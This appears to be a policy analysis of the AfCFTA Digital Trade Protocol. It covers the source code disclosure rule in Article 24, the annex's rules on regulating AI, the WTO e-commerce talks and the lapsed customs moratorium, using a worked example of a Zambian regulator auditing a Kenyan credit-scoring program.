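The differences may also be easier to fix than they look. *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa* (Abdulquadir, 2026), a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, compared the laws of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa with the protocol and its data annex in five areas, from the laws' foundations and scope to the institutions that apply them. It found few deep legal conflicts and attributed most of the differences to the capacity of those institutions, their methods and the order in which countries introduce rules.

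Makumbirofa and colleagues want governments to harmonise their laws, while Abdulquadir thinks compatible laws are enough. The thesis also covers three large countries that already have privacy laws and regulators. To comply, they may mostly need staff, guidance and faster approvals. A country with no privacy law would first have to pass one, and until it did, the other State Parties could lawfully keep their data from it.

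## Could trade commitments limit how African governments regulate AI?

Trade commitments could limit African AI regulation, but less than critics fear, and mostly through rules that African governments wrote. Once the Digital Trade Protocol is in force, a government generally will not be able to demand source code from another member country's company before the company's software goes on sale, but it will still be able to demand the code when it investigates a complaint. The 2024 text from the WTO e-commerce talks, which most African governments stayed out of, has no source code rule.

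### Hlomani's own statements

Hlomani has written about AI and about trade, but rarely about the two together. The 2023 paper mentions AI only in passing. Hlomani and Ncube expected that common African approaches to data would help shape the WTO's agenda. They also accepted that each state has the right to pass its own laws.

He comes closest to the policy space argument in *The Political Economy of African AI*, a primer written with four colleagues at Research ICT Africa (Timcke, Makumbirofa and colleagues, 2024). They want African states to do more to protect workers from trade agreements that put the free movement of capital first. They also write that current trade and intellectual property regimes enable data flows that let companies enclose public knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the strong support for free data flows in the 2023 paper. But the chapter draws on an article that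 Timcke wrote alone, so it may reflect his views more than Hlomani's. Neither passage deals with a regulator's access to software.

Sandra Makumbirofa presented two slide decks from the African School on Internet Governance, a training programme, and neither mentions Hlomani. *Trade, secrecy and loss* criticises the protocol's source code rule and the secrecy of the negotiations. *Data governance and cross-border data flows in Africa* counts strict localisation rules among the obstacles to a single digital market and advises governments to avoid protectionist data policies. Hlomani does not appear to have published a view on source code rules.

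### The source code rule

Article 24 of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* bars governments from demanding the source code of software owned by a person or company from another State Party as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". It does not apply to open-source licences or freely negotiated contracts, so a bank buying a program can still negotiate to see its code.

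The same article lets regulators and courts order a company to preserve the code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, audit or court case. They may also demand it for public interest reasons, which the negotiators left for an annex to specify. In both cases they must guard against unauthorised disclosure.

The annex, in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *Compiled Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol* (2025), lists seven such reasons, including public safety, health, and the prevention of fraud and of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". In trade agreements, that last phrase usually refers to unfair treatment of countries or their companies. Here it is a reason to open up a program, so it presumably also covers unfair treatment of people.

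The conditions are demanding. A regulator may not unreasonably harm the company's legitimate interests or restrict trade more than its purpose requires. Once it has the code, it must tell the company its decision within three months, and the company must be able to appeal.

Cybersecurity may be the biggest obstacle. The regulator must protect the code against leaks and prove its competence to an authority "mutually agreed to by both parties". If it fails, it "shall be denied access". The annex does not identify the two parties. If the company is one of them, it could delay an inspection for months by rejecting every proposed assessor. According to Makumbirofa's second deck, some African data protection authorities are not yet operating and others have too little capacity. The countries with the weakest regulators may therefore find it hardest to use the exception.

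A regulator with a specific complaint could argue that these conditions do not apply to it, because Article 24 leaves only the public interest reasons to the annex. The company would reply that the annex refers to the whole paragraph, including investigations. Both readings are plausible.

### An example: credit scoring in Zambia

Suppose a Kenyan company sells Zambian banks a program that predicts who will repay a loan, and both countries have ratified the protocol. Zambia's regulator wants to read the code of every such program before any bank uses it. Article 24 generally prevents Zambia from requiring this for the Kenyan program. Zambia could try to justify the requirement as a way to prevent discrimination, but it would have to show why a narrower check would not be enough.

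A year later, women complain that the program refuses them more often than men with the same income. The regulator now has a specific investigation, so it can order the company to hand over the code. The order to preserve the code is also useful, because the company may have updated the program several times since the refusals.

The reason for the refusals may lie in the program's weights, though, and these are probably outside Article 24, because the annex defines source code as instructions "written by a programmer" in a programming language. The regulator could therefore ask for the weights without going through the source code procedure. (The definition also leaves room for an argument about code that an AI system wrote.)

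The regulator could also test the program without seeing inside it, by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. This test would miss a program that isn't given an applicant's sex but infers it from her job or shopping. To catch that, the regulator would need the records of real applicants. The annex on data transfers allows access to them, but with the same safeguards as for source code, including the cybersecurity test.

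If the regulator has no AI specialists, it may want a university to examine the code. This is risky because the annex counts anyone other than the code's owner as a third party and treats a third party's acquisition of the code as a dishonest commercial practice. Having specialists work in the regulator's office, under its authority, would probably be safer than sending a copy to a laboratory.

Hlomani and Timcke propose that civil society groups should be able to examine the algorithms officials use in elections. The annex would make that difficult for software on the open market. But the protocol does not apply to government procurement, so an electoral commission could refuse to buy a system unless the contract allowed independent audits.

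If the seller is Irish, Article 24 does not protect it, and Zambia could demand its code before the first sale unless Zambia had promised otherwise in another treaty. The same is true of a company from an African country that has not ratified the protocol. If the Irish company had a substantial subsidiary in Nairobi, the subsidiary could claim protection for software it owned, but probably not for software it sold under licence from its Irish parent.

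As a result, Zambia could, oddly, require more of an Irish or Zambian company than of a Kenyan one. Much of the AI used in Africa will also fall outside Article 24 because, as Timcke and colleagues point out, African countries rely on imported systems.

### The rules written for AI

Article 34 of the protocol covers "emerging and advanced technologies", which its annex defines to include AI and machine learning. Governments agree to make it easier to adopt and regulate these technologies. They must also develop frameworks for using them ethically and safely, "as appropriate".

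The annex turns this into a firmer duty to have standards and regulations that keep AI safe, responsible and ethical, so a State Party that did nothing about AI could be in breach. That would be a change for many of them, because no African country had a dedicated AI law when Timcke and colleagues published their primer in 2024. The African Union's AI strategy has similar aims. The South Centre's *Mapping Africa's Digital Trade* (2025) lists fairness and accountability among the strategy's principles, and reducing risks among its five areas of work.

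But the annex also restricts how governments regulate. Their rules must not limit AI use more than their purpose requires. Officials must weigh harms against benefits and check whether existing laws already deal with the risk. They must also compare a technology with what would happen without it. For credit scoring, that means asking whether the program treats women worse than human loan officers did. That is a sensible question, but a small ministry may not have the data to answer it.

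Suppose Zambia required a bank employee to approve every automated loan refusal. Kenya could object that a right to appeal would protect applicants just as well and cost lenders less. Zambia might answer that few applicants appeal, or even know that the decision was automated. If the two governments could not settle the dispute, a panel under the AfCFTA's dispute rules would decide it, and the outcome would depend heavily on evidence about how applicants behave.

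Two other rules limit industrial policy. A government may not exclude a company from another State Party solely because it uses AI, and it may not treat AI from another State Party worse than similar AI developed at home. For example, Zambia could not give local developers lighter safety rules.

A general exception lets governments depart from the annex for aims such as protecting public safety, health and welfare or preventing fraud. It repeats the condition that a measure must not restrict AI more than necessary, so it would help a government defend a ban on a dangerous product but not a rule that had already failed that test. Article 4 of the protocol recognises a right to regulate without that condition, but a panel would probably not let such a general statement override the detailed rules that follow it.

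### The WTO talks

Most African governments stayed out of the Joint Initiative on E-commerce when it began in 2019. Nigeria, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire and Mauritius were among the few that joined. Many of the others preferred the WTO's older work programme on e-commerce, which includes every member. South Africa and India also argued that a group of members could not add rules to the WTO system without the consent of the rest. Many African governments also stayed out because they had small delegations in Geneva and no settled digital policy to defend.

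The early WTO drafts included a source code rule, and Makumbirofa's first deck shows one of them beside Article 24. In that draft, the reference to algorithms and the softer phrase "to the extent practicable" were in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. Her slide quotes Article 24 without any mention of algorithms, but the adopted article includes them and has no such softening phrase. African governments thus accepted in full a rule whose wording WTO negotiators were still disputing.

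The United States had been a leading supporter of strong rules on data and source code. In 2023 it abandoned its proposals on data flows, local storage and source code because it wanted to leave Congress room to decide how to regulate technology companies. The text the negotiators published in July 2024 left out all three. It kept rules on electronic signatures, online consumer protection, personal data and spam, and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions between the countries that join. The United States did not endorse even this version, and South Africa and India opposed adding it to the WTO's rulebook.

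Hlomani and Ncube hoped for a common African approach, and one did emerge. African governments made free data flows the default among themselves and adopted a source code rule. Five months later, the WTO negotiators published a text with neither. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because Zambia gives up much less freedom to regulate by making a promise to a Kenyan software company than by making the same promise to every large technology company in the world.

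### The e-commerce moratorium

The e-commerce moratorium is about revenue. WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and ministers renewed the promise every few years. In 2024 they agreed that it would expire by the end of March 2026 unless they extended it. They failed to extend it at their conference in Yaoundé that month, and it lapsed.

Critics such as the South Centre argue that the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions costs developing countries money. Governments can charge duty on a film imported on disc but not on the same film downloaded, and the loss grows as more goods become digital. Without the moratorium, a government could charge duty on the download too, unless it has given up that right in another agreement.

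Article 6 of the protocol bans customs duties on digital products from other State Parties, provided the products meet the rules of origin. Once the article applies, Ghana could not charge duty on qualifying Kenyan software, but the article would not stop it from charging duty on software from California. The article would also allow internal taxes on both, such as value added tax, which may be easier to collect than a duty on a stream of data.

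A customs duty on foreign AI tools would mainly raise their price for the clinics, schools and start-ups that use them. It might give local developers some protection, but it would not help a regulator find out why a program refuses loans to women.

### The dispute over policy space

The strongest criticism concerns bans on source code disclosure. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that these bans make AI harder to regulate because some essential checks and audits require access to the code. Rethink Trade, an American campaign group, sees such clauses as a way for technology companies to use trade agreements against domestic rules on privacy and AI. An article on the African news site AANTV warns that the protocol's ban may weaken AI regulation, make it harder to examine social media algorithms that affect children, and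 block technology transfers to local start-ups.

Article 24 partly addresses this because its exceptions include audits and inspections, which a regulator investigating harm to children could rely on. The critics are right about routine checks. A regulator that wants to prevent harm needs to check programs before anyone complains, and the word "specific" makes it uncertain whether a yearly audit of every credit-scoring program would qualify. Makumbirofa, writing before governments adopted the annex, thought it could deal with the ban "adequately, albeit not optimally". Given the cybersecurity test, even that seems slightly too favorable.

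The worry about start-ups is also justified. The annex lists technology transfer among its objectives but not among its seven reasons for disclosure. A government therefore could not make a Kenyan company share its code with Zambian competitors as a condition of entering the market, a demand the rule is meant to prevent.

On the other side, tralac, a trade law centre in South Africa, stresses that African companies need cheap access to cloud and AI services. Kenya's draft AI guidance could limit that access. It includes a privacy requirement that, according to CIPESA, could lead to blanket data localisation and hinder cloud computing and the use of AI models hosted abroad. CIPESA wants Kenya to align the requirement with the protocol. A Nairobi start-up that relies on a foreign model might have to withdraw its product if customers' questions could not leave the country.

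The protocol would help that start-up only if the servers were in another State Party. It does not cover most of the large AI companies, which disappoints supporters but should reassure critics.

Other treaties could change that. The protocol lets a State Party sign trade deals with outside countries, but it must offer the other State Parties any advantage it grants in those deals, on a reciprocal basis. If Kenya promised the United States a source code rule with fewer exceptions than Article 24, Zambian and Ghanaian companies could seek the same treatment in Kenya. Kenya's regulator would then have less access to the source code of American software and, before long, of African software too.
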